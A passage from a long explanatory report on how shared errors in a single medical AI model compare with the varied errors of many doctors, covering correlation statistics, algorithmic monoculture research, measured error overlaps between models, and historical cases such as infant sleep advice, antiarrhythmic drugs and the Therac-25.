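|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Expected errors | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Standard deviation if all errors were independent | 218 | 171 |
| Standard deviation with r = 0.01 | about 1,000 | about 17,000 |

Some of the 500 doctors are worse than average and some are better, so their differences mostly cancel out, but a single model has no other models to offset its faults.

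To find the chance that the model does worse than the doctors, we also have to assume a shape for the distribution of its error rate. A common choice is the beta-binomial, which treats the error rate as a random draw, here with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (Elmore, 2020) describes it as the gold standard for grouped yes-or-no data over much of the past forty years. With this distribution, the model makes more errors than the doctors about 12% of the time and more than 80,000 errors about 1.2% of the time. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution also gives 12% for the first figure but only 0.2% for the second, so the choice of distribution matters most for the worst outcomes.

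The value of r is only illustrative. It is plausible for patients grouped by practice, since Stuart, Becque and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, found a median correlation of 0.016 over 55 outcomes in 17 trials. But those outcomes were things like the severity of symptoms, not doctors' errors, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a model. The result for the model depends heavily on it:

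| Correlation between the model's errors | Standard deviation | Chance of more errors than the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 5,400 | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 17,100 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 38,100 | 20% |

The mean and the correlation don't fully determine the risk. Suppose the model normally has an error rate of 2.8%, but there is a 1% chance that a single defect causes errors everywhere at once (a common-cause fault) and raises the rate to 20%. The mean is still 3% and r is still about 0.01. The model now has only a 1% chance of doing worse than the doctors, but if the fault occurs, it makes 200,000 errors. A regulator who knew only the mean and r couldn't tell this model from the one in the table.

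We can treat the error rate of a fixed piece of software as random because of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* uses to link correlation to a random rate. If the events in a long yes-or-no series are correlated and their order doesn't matter, they behave as if they were independent but shared an unknown rate. The spread of 17,000 therefore reflects our uncertainty about the model's error rate on these patients.

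Testing can remove some of that uncertainty. If this version had a 3% error rate in a trial of 10,000 representative patients, the standard error would be only 0.17 percentage points, and the chance that it does worse than the doctors on similar patients would be close to zero. The 12% figure applies when nobody has run such a trial, or when the software or the patients have changed since.

### What happens to a second opinion

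Correlation also matters when two readers look at the same patient. Suppose each of them misses 10% of the patients who have a disease, and a patient gets treated if either reader finds it. The formula for two errors then gives the chance that both miss the same patient. For 1,000 patients with the disease:

| Correlation between the readers' misses | First reader misses | Second reader catches | Both miss |
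|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 90 | 10 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 (5.5%) |
| 1 (always the same patients) | 100 | 0 | 100 (10%) |

Adding more readers is a poor substitute for having independent ones. If the correlation between any two readers' errors is 0.5 and the number of readers who miss a patient follows a beta-binomial distribution, ten readers together still miss 1.3% of the patients, which is more than two independent readers would miss.

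Independence can even be worth more than accuracy. Suppose a hospital's first reader is a model that misses 10% of patients with the disease. The second reader could be another model that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, or a doctor who misses 15%, independently of the model. The two models together miss 3.8% of these patients, while the first model and the doctor together miss 1.5%. The hospital should choose the doctor, even though the doctor alone misses three times as many patients as the second model.

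Two readers whose errors are independent do raise more false alarms between them than two whose errors are correlated. If each reader raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, at least one of them does so for 19% of healthy patients when their errors are independent, compared with 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Whether the second reader is worth having still depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

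This correlation is separate from the one in the million-patient example, and a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. Suppose a model always misses torn aortas but hardly ever misses anything else. A second opinion from another copy won't help catch a torn aorta. But if the number of torn aortas is about the same every year, the model's yearly number of errors will be too.

### Whether lower expected harm is enough

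The simplest argument for using the model in hospitals is that it makes 20,000 fewer errors on average. We assume for now that every error does the same harm, since the previous section dealt with unequal harms. The model's 12% chance of doing worse than the doctors doesn't refute this argument, because its average of 30,000 errors already includes those outcomes.

The argument fails if the average is wrong. Suppose there is a one in six chance that the model's real error rate is 15%, because the test patients were easier than the real ones. The expected rate is then 5%, the same as the doctors'. A larger trial in the same place may not help. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* uses the design effect to calculate how much information is lost when patients are grouped. If r is 0.01 within a hospital, 10,000 patients from one hospital provide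 only as much information about the average hospital as 99 independent patients would. The same number spread evenly across 20 hospitals provides as much as about 1,670. A model that will run everywhere is therefore better tested on 500 patients in each of 20 hospitals than on 10,000 in one.

Another objection is that harm may grow faster than the number of errors, because hospital capacity is limited. Suppose hospitals can handle 60,000 errors a year, and errors beyond that do extra damage because the beds are full. The doctors would practically never exceed the limit. The model would exceed it in about 6% of years, and its average excess, counting the years with none, would be about 750 errors. To cancel out the model's advantage of 20,000 errors, each excess error would have to do roughly 27 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That could happen in an epidemic, but it is a strong assumption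 for a normal year.

Agriculture has a similar problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) studies farms that take advice from the same model and so apply too much or too little fertiliser together. It assumes that the cost grows with the square of the total imbalance. If harm to patients grew with the square of the number of errors, the model in the example would still do less harm than the doctors at r = 0.01, but more if r were above about 0.055. So capacity is a good reason to measure the correlation before deciding, but not a reason to reject every shared model.

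Errors can cause irreversible harm whether a doctor or the model makes them. Lives saved in a good year don't compensate a person who dies in a bad one, nor do they compensate the people harmed by the doctors' additional 20,000 errors. Anyone who prefers the doctors because their total is steadier has to explain why steadiness justifies that many more errors. Irreversibility is a better argument against decisions that can't be undone, such as closing the training posts that produce new doctors. If the model does badly, a hospital that can go back to its doctors can limit the harm to one bad year, but if they have left, the harm continues.

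Those doctors can also notice a model's faults. Suppose a model advises people with chest pain to wait if an antacid has helped, and several of them later arrive at an emergency department with heart attacks. A doctor there may well wonder who told them to wait. If the emergency department uses the same model, the earlier advice may pass as reasonable, and the fault will probably go undetected for longer. This seems the most serious of the four objections, because nobody can fix a shared fault until someone finds it.

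*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), however, argues that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect when every firm uses one algorithm, because investigators can trace the outcomes to a single ranking. The same could be true of a medical model, since one audit covers every clinic. But the auditors would need to know which patients had the disease, and they can't rely on the model for that.

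### Several vendors, staged release and withdrawal

A health system could divide its patients among several models. Suppose four vendors each treat a quarter of the million patients, and each has an expected error rate of 3%. If their error rates vary independently, the standard deviation falls from 17,000 to about 8,500, and the chance of doing worse than the doctors falls from 12% to about 2%. If the correlation between the vendors' error rates is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 13,500 and the chance of doing worse than the doctors is about 8%.

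Diversity may also reduce accuracy. If one vendor has a 3% error rate and the other three have 4%, using all four raises the expected number of errors from 30,000 to 37,500. The fertiliser study looks for the mix of models that lowers the shared risk while keeping accuracy above a set minimum.

The benefit also depends on how different the vendors' models really are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that using several LLMs is "not a panacea", because their outputs are correlated too. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain one way this can happen. If several firms trained their models on the same data, a person who applies to all of them may in effect get only one chance. Suppose a rare form of a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and the shared training data cover 10,000 patients. There is a 37% chance that the data include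 nobody with it, which would leave every vendor's model without any evidence about it. With data on 50,000 patients, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Cohen and her co-authors distinguish this from errors caused by randomness in training. If a model misses a disease because of an unlucky training run, retraining it on the same data may fix the problem, but only more data will help if the disease isn't in the data.

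A hospital could also run several models on every patient and combine their answers. If three models with independent errors each get 3% of patients wrong, a majority vote is wrong for only about 0.26%. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, pooling all the estimates gave the best results, letting each firm use its own estimate came second, and using a single shared estimate came last. But pooling turns the models into one system, so a fault they share still reaches every patient.

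Staged release limits the damage from a bad version. Suppose a new version goes to 10,000 patients first, and its true error rate is 8% instead of 3%. It will make about 800 errors instead of 300, a difference far too large to be chance. A full release to a million patients would have produced 80,000 errors. But someone has to follow the first patients for long enough to count the errors, including failures to act. Those patients must also resemble the later ones, which they may not if the hospital starts with its easiest cases.

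A vendor can replace a faulty version of the model in every clinic in a day, whereas changing a habit that 500 doctors share could take years of retraining. In the million-patient example, suppose the health system goes back to its doctors if the model's error rate is above 5%. Not counting the errors made before the health system finds this out, the expected total falls from 30,000 to about 28,400, and nearly all the risk of doing worse than the doctors is removed. This assumes that the doctors are still available and still make errors with only 5% of patients. If the model has replaced them completely, the health system can go back only to an earlier version, which may have the same fault.

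### Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem

A health system with several vendors needs some clinics to choose the less popular models. But each clinic has a good reason to buy whichever model is most accurate for its own patients, and the usual tests encourage this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, points out that standard evaluation checks only whether a single deployment beats a baseline. A model could get the best score on every such test and still add a large risk shared by all the clinics that use it.

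Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In its hiring example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the available candidate it ranked highest.

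The theorem needs two conditions:

- Suppose two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best. The candidate whom either ranking puts first must be better, on average, than the one it puts second.
- The firm that chooses second must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer, whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators. This is because when both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose takes the next name on a list the first has already picked from. Its own human evaluator would have assessed the candidates independently and might have found someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding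 a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, both firms gain by sharing it. The losses in the worked examples are also small. With three candidates and one standard kind of random error, the firms lose about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under Plackett–Luce, another common model of ranking, sharing has no effect.

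*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms that each choose what is best for themselves get at least half of the best total they could achieve together, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This limit on the loss isn't very reassuring for medicine, where halving the quality of care would be a disaster. It also requires that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no limit. A medical model that consistently underestimates the risk in one group of patients could break the condition.

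Some of the assumptions fit medicine well. Clinics that use the same model get the same tendencies, and each clinic chooses for its own patients without considering how its independence benefits everyone else. The assumption that human evaluators are independent fits less well. Hedden and Raghavan object that people also make correlated errors because of shared culture, common biases and overlapping information, and this applies to doctors who trained from the same textbooks.

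The theorem's assumption that firms compete for the same candidate doesn't fit diagnosis. When one firm hires somebody, the other can't, but a correct diagnosis at one clinic takes nothing away from another. If a model is more accurate than doctors with each patient, it will make fewer errors in total, however many clinics share it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a shared model would lower the average quality of diagnosis. It could apply where hospitals compete for something scarce, for instance if they all used one algorithm to rank applicants for residency. A patient who goes to a second clinic is in a similar position to the second firm, since an independent assessment is worth more to her than a repeat of the first.

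Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because its structure is different, but one of their results seems to fit it better than it fits hiring. They simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each taking whichever has the better record so far. If everybody shares one record, an unlucky start can make the better option look worse, so nobody tries it again. When the simulation split people into groups with separate records, they identified the better option more often. The effect is weaker in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same person and have to try others. But every clinic can prescribe the same drug, so a country that relied on one model could abandon a better treatment after a few bad results. Randomised trials avoid this by deliberately giving each treatment to some patients. A model that picks the treatment with the best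 record would not do this unless somebody designed it to.

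## How far errors are shared between copies, between models and between doctors

The correlations in the million-patient example were illustrative. Researchers have measured some real ones, mostly by giving several models the same cases and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. These tests show how useful a second opinion is. They show less about how much a country's yearly total of errors could vary, because that depends on whether mistakes with different patients are correlated.

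### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share every gap in its training data and every shortcut it learned. Their answers can still differ, partly because of randomness and partly because each clinic supplies its own instructions, sources and patient records.

Suppose a woman has chest pain that eases after an antacid, and a model underestimates the danger of such pain. One clinic's product makes the model ask about exertion first, and her answer reveals the danger. Another clinic's product retrieves a guideline warning that relief from an antacid doesn't rule out a heart attack. A third does neither and tells her to wait. All three copies of the model have the same weakness, but it affects only some patients with this kind of pain.

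Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 patients have the misleading feature, and the model gets 60% of them wrong but only 0.5% of everyone else, for a total of 169 errors. If a second copy sees the same patients and its random variation is independent of the first's, it will repeat about 72 of those errors. A reader with the same error rate but fully independent errors would repeat about three. Each copy still gives more than 98% of patients the right answer.

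Making a model's output more random doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a model wrote code that varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the randomness settings or the prompt didn't restore the variety.

Training part of the model locally may not help much either. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied software that outlines organs, polyps and tumours in medical images. Each program had a pretrained encoder, which turns the image into features, and a small final layer, which turns the features into an outline. The team kept each encoder fixed and trained the final layer four times from different random starting points. They scored each outline by its overlap with the experts' outline and compared the programs' scores across images.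 For pairs of programs that shared an encoder, or used sibling encoders from one release, the correlation between scores averaged 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. Their outlines also tended to be wrong in the same places.

All those final layers learned from the same images, so two hospitals that used their own patients' images would probably get less similar results, though it is unclear how much less. When the team trained a standard program called nnU-Net on five overlapping subsets of the data, the correlation was 0.83 between two programs trained on the same subset and 0.76 between two trained on different subsets.

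Insurers care about shared errors because one fault could bring many claims at once. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), written by staff of Munich Re and one of its subsidiaries, gives the example of hospitals that build drug-dosing models from similar public data. Its tests used no medical data. In one, eight models predicted Californian house prices, each trained without a different one of the eight inputs, and their errors had moderate to strong correlations. Leaving out the local population made little difference, because the predictions depended mostly on location and income. Models from hospitals that record slightly different things about their patients may also make correlated errors.

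### Different models, the same wrong answer

A model from a second company should make more independent errors than a second copy of the same model. Kim's team tested how independent different models' errors are, using LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm (71 models) and 42% of the time on HuggingFace (349 models). If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time on Helm and 13% on HuggingFace.

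This shows how often a clinic that checks one model against another would be falsely reassured, which is different from how often both models are wrong. If the models disagree, someone knows to look again, but if both give the same wrong answer, the clinic sees no sign of a problem.

Random picking is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question about chest pain offers a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a cataract and a broken toe, students will seldom choose the last two, so two students who both get it wrong will often give the same answer even if they worked separately. Some of the matching errors between models therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

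Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predicted matching errors:

- Two models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm.
- A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with that information. Models of similar size also matched more.
- More accurate models matched more, even when they came from different companies. By the team's figures for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 74% of the time.

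The last of these matters most for medicine, because hospitals will want the most accurate models. However, the questions covered general knowledge and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current medical systems.

Models with different brand names may still make the same errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In medical imaging, Choi and colleagues compared two published systems for outlining abdominal organs and found correlations of 0.98 on CT scans and 0.92 on MRI, probably at least partly because the developers of one system had used the other to help label their training data.

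Shared mistakes can also distort tests of LLMs. When Kim's team marked other models against one LLM's answers, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that LLM, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the LLM had made the same mistake. Several of the medical studies described earlier used LLM graders. Graders that worked from physicians' ratings, as NOHARM's did, should have less of this problem than graders that relied on their own knowledge.

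There is less evidence on medical questions. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of LLMs on medical cases, compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst. On average, the cases on both of two models' lists made up 24% of the cases on either list, which means that about 39 cases were on both. Two lists drawn at random from 1,000 cases would share about ten, and fewer if the test were larger, so the overlap is probably well above chance. The paper nevertheless treats it as low and concludes that the failures are specific to each model. The leading models also failed in similar ways, most often by neglecting something about the particular patient, such as another illness.

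Choi and colleagues provide the most detailed medical measurements. Across five tasks, pairs of programs with different encoders had average correlations of 0.23 to 0.68. When the team counted outlines scoring in the bottom third of all results as failures, four programs with different encoders were equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. Programs also became less independent when the team retrained the encoders themselves to outline the optic cup, a part of the eye that doctors examine for glaucoma. The average correlation between different programs rose from 0.31 to about 0.6. The images came from public collections, and nobody followed the patients.

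Independently written programs can also share errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of one program were each run on a million tests. Versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

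### Patients whom every system fails

If one system makes a mistake about a patient, she may be able to try another, unless they all fail her. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) use the term systemic failure for cases in which every system fails the same person. They first studied commercial systems that recognise facial expressions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text, with three companies' systems for each task. On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. The team found more shared failures than independence would predict on all eleven datasets.

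Improvements mostly helped people whom the other systems already served. When a company improved its system between 2020 and 2022, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix. One Amazon system fixed 78 such cases and got 78 new ones wrong. A medical model's average performance could rise in the same way without helping the patients who most need another option.

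Toups and colleagues then examined how two models and two dermatologists had classified skin lesions as cancerous or harmless, using 656 photographs with biopsy results. The two models tended to succeed and fail on the same images. The two dermatologists did too, and their results were more alike than the models'.

This study comes closest to a direct comparison of models with doctors, and it counts against the assumption that doctors' errors are more varied. But it involved only two models and two dermatologists. The models date from 2017 and 2020, and the dermatologists worked from photographs, which removes many of the differences between doctors in a clinic, such as the questions they ask. The models also came from different developers, whereas two copies of one classifier would have failed on exactly the same images.

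For the darkest skin, the share of images that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than it would have been if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points lower. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind between skin tones, although earlier work on the same images had found that both doctors and models were less accurate on dark skin. When one model is wrong about a patient with dark skin, trying the other therefore helps less than it would for a patient with light skin.

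Hedden and Raghavan think people worry too much about exclusion. In hiring, their main example, the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of candidates end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. They also argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily put whole groups at greater risk. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared algorithm will certainly exclude a whole group. If no available algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate algorithms still could by chance.

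The argument about fixed numbers applies to medicine only where care is rationed. If 50 patients need intensive care and there are 40 beds, ten will go without, however many algorithms the hospitals use. Correct diagnoses have no fixed supply, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm would exclude more people in settings like this. Their example is acting awards, which every jury could give to the same actor. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a jury or a firm gains by noticing someone the others overlook. Clinics have less to gain from this, since patients can rarely tell which clinic diagnoses more accurately.

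### Why the measured amount depends on the baseline

Showing that models fail together too often requires an estimate of how often independent models would do so. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and 100 are hard. Two readers who never influence each other each misdiagnose 1% of the easy patients and 41% of the hard ones, or 50 patients in total. Someone who knew only their 5% error rates would expect 2.5 shared errors, but there will be about 17 because both readers have trouble with the same 100 patients. An analyst who allowed for difficulty would expect about 17 and find no excess.

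In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this adjustment on the leaderboards that Kim's team used. The correlations shrank a lot, and some became slightly negative. The result is more credible because Garg also worked on the earlier study and is partly revising his own conclusion.

But the adjustment can remove too much. Analysts don't know in advance which questions are hard, so they have to infer it from how many models get them wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them nearly vanished, because any question those models tended to miss counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They can't tell whether the Helm models are really independent or so similar that the method hides the similarity.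 They conclude that some of the similarity among the HuggingFace models is real, because those models grouped by who had built them rather than by which subjects they were good at.

The 17 patients in the example get two wrong answers whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters when a hospital decides how to respond. If a case is hard because the record lacks the crucial fact, another model won't solve it, and somebody has to examine the patient. If it is hard only for models that learned from the same data, a doctor may find it easy.

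The medical studies contain some evidence for both explanations. On skin lesions that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together almost exactly as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so the excess shared failures came from images that people also found difficult. But in the imaging study, programs that shared an encoder still failed together more than programs that didn't, even after Choi and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

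The most useful baseline for full replacement would be the overlap in errors between two doctors who see the same patients, because a shared model would replace that overlap. These studies measured it only for the skin photographs.

### How doctors come to share an error

Shared textbooks, guidelines and drug marketing can mislead a whole profession at once.

For decades, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. They thought that this would stop babies from choking on vomit, and that it reduced crying and flattening of the head. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended front sleeping in his popular childcare book from the 1956 edition until 1985, according to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, a paper that uses the episode as a warning about weak evidence.

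In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) found books published from 1943 to 1988 that recommended front sleeping for babies. Yet the studies available by 1970, taken together, already showed that the odds of sudden infant death were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

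That estimate assumes that doctors and parents would have acted on the review, and the early evidence was not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for the 1970 figure began at 1.15, which would be only a slight increase. Later studies provided stronger evidence, with ratios from 2.3 to 13.1, according to *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1992 that babies sleep on their backs or sides, and the national "Back to Sleep" campaign followed in 1994. The Georgia Department of Public Health credits the campaign with a dramatic drop in deaths.

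Researchers could detect this error because not every family followed the advice. They compared babies who had died with babies who hadn't, and some in each group had slept on their backs. If a single model had advised every parent and every parent had obeyed, researchers would have had no differences in sleeping position to compare.

Variation gave less protection against the second error. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so cardiologists reasoned that the drugs would save lives. Doctors had used older drugs for this purpose since at least the 1970s, and US regulators approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986. The manufacturers promoted them to cardiologists, but the theory was also persuasive, so it is hard to say how many prescriptions the marketing added.

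The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the two drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, and doctors largely gave up the practice. Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (1995), a history of the episode, puts American deaths in the tens of thousands. At the trial's excess death rate of 4.8 percentage points, 20,000 deaths would mean that about 410,000 people had taken the drugs for ten months. The true number depends on how many people took them, for how long, and whether their risk matched that of the trial's patients.

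A cardiologist whose patient died while taking one of these drugs had little reason to suspect the drug, because such patients were already at high risk of dying. It took a randomised trial to show the harm, and a trial would still have been needed if a single model had written all the prescriptions.

Replacing doctors with an LLM wouldn't remove errors like these, because the model learns from what doctors have written. A model trained on the childcare books of 1970 would probably have recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts too. Amoei and colleagues argue that a model may also absorb habits of reasoning from medical text, along with the facts. A quick update could correct the model, but only after someone had noticed the new evidence.

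### One model compared with many doctors

A health system that relied on one model would almost certainly have more correlated errors than medicine has now. The difference is clearest for second opinions. Suppose two readers each miss 100 of 1,000 patients who have a disease. If the correlations from the imaging study applied to missed disease, a second copy of the same model would catch between 4 and 12 of the 100 that the first missed, while a different model would catch between 29 and 69. These figures are rough because the study measured the quality of outlines, not missed diagnoses.

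Two doctors might fall anywhere in the second range, or outside it. The dermatology result suggests they may be no more independent than two different models. A doctor paired with a model looks more promising. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which the errors of doctors and LLMs differed more than the errors of two LLMs did. But they also cite breast screening research which found that lesions radiologists struggle with are often difficult for AI too.

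The comparison is much less certain for a country's total number of errors. In the million-patient example, the standard deviation was about 1,000 errors for the 500 doctors and 17,000 for the model. That calculation assumed that different doctors' errors were unrelated, which the two reversals show is false. If the correlation between an error with one doctor's patient and an error with another doctor's patient were only 0.001, the doctors' standard deviation would rise to about 7,000. At a correlation of about 0.006, it would equal the model's. None of the studies above measured this correlation for doctors or the corresponding figure for a medical model in use.

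As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no hospital that already uses LLMs has published a count of how often its unaided clinicians and its model were wrong about the same cases. They propose that hospitals make this count before adopting a model, and suggest as one possible limit that shared errors be no more than 1.2 times the number expected if the two erred independently. In their worked example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Even if those errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of being precise enough to confirm that the limit was met. An audit of 20,000 cases, each with a reliable diagnosis to check against, would have a 60% chance.

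## Faults that reached many patients, and how they were found

A fault that gets past a hospital's audit goes on reaching patients until somebody notices it and puts it right. The number of patients it affects is

patients seen per day × share affected × days until someone finds and fixes the fault

To get the number harmed, multiply by the chance that an affected patient comes to harm.

Suppose a model sees 100,000 patients a day and has a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 of them. The fault would affect 100 patients a day, or 6,000 if it lasted 60 days. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, and has a bad habit that affects 1 in 20 of them would affect one patient per working day. Over 20 years that adds up to 4,400 patients, a total the model's fault would reach in 44 days.

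But a model that sees 100,000 patients a day replaces about 5,000 doctors. If one in fifty of those doctors, or 100 in all, has a habit like this, together they affect 100 patients a day, as many as the model's fault does, and their habits may last 20 years. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how long faults last and how often the model develops new ones. A model that developed another fault of this size every 60 days would affect as many patients as those 100 doctors.

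Four real cases show how long faults can last. Two involved ordinary software, two involved predictive AI models, and none involved an LLM.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, and its software contained no AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987. Only 11 machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture slides of the same title about the paper.

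The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients on its machine over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She had plenty of practice, so she quickly moved the cursor up and corrected it. One part of the software had already read the first entry and did not read the correction, while another part set up the machine for the corrected entry. The program did not check that both parts were using the same entry.

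The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so the operator told the machine to proceed. He died five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the message and suggested an electrical fault. An engineering firm found no sign of one, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

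The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will by editing the prescription fast enough. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

By then, ten months had passed since the first overdose. A woman in Yakima, Washington, had developed striped red marks on her hip after treatment in December 1985. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but the wires didn't match the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Yet AECL had modified the Yakima machine in September 1985 because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and had told the hospital that the changes made it at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital's physicist later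 said this was why the staff didn't believe there had been an overdose.

An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses sometimes blew three times a week when new students were learning to use it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, worked out why only after he heard about the accidents in Tyler. The error had never put a patient at risk, because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. AECL relied largely on software for this protection in the Therac-25. A medical model's faults could stay hidden in the same way while doctors correct its output, then become dangerous once a hospital removes the doctors.

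Even after Hager's discovery, another patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987. Leveson and Turner argue that focusing on individual bugs was the wrong approach, because almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions. They see the basic mistakes as poor engineering practice and a design that depended on software for safety.

### The missing breast-screening invitations

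On 2 May 2018 the British health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that England's breast-screening programme had failed to invite an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 to their final screening since 2009. According to Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018), the best estimate at the time was that this had shortened between 135 and 270 lives. Officials had told Hunt that a computer algorithm had caused the failure.

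The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that most of this was wrong. The programme had always invited women every three years according to their year of birth, so their last invitation came in the year they turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013 a new specification said that invitations should continue "until they reach the age of 71". Nobody seems to have intended to change the policy, and nobody changed the software or told the screening units. When officials later compared the invitations with the specification, tens of thousands of women appeared to have missed one.

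Public Health England, the agency that supported the programme, wrote to about 196,000 women and later found that 74,000 of them should not have been on the list. Of the other 122,000, about 117,000 had received their last invitation when the programme had always intended. Only about 5,000 women had missed out on a last invitation over nine years. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018), the government lowered the estimate of shortened lives to between zero and 34.

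Most of the 5,000 missed invitations happened because staff struggled with awkward software. They had to enter the same details in two systems and sometimes got them wrong. A woman who moved to a new family doctor could be missed between two rounds of screening unless staff ran a monthly check and acted on the results. Some units also ran late, so a woman due for screening at 70 could turn 71 and drop off the list before being invited.

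The software also had a real fault, though it affected few women. The programme was running a trial of screening at younger and older ages, and the algorithm that assigned women to the trial could wrongly exclude some 69-year-olds if staff entered a later date for the batch. In 2009, the company that maintained the software questioned the use of that date. The government official responsible told it to carry on, even though it was known that units entered the date in different ways.

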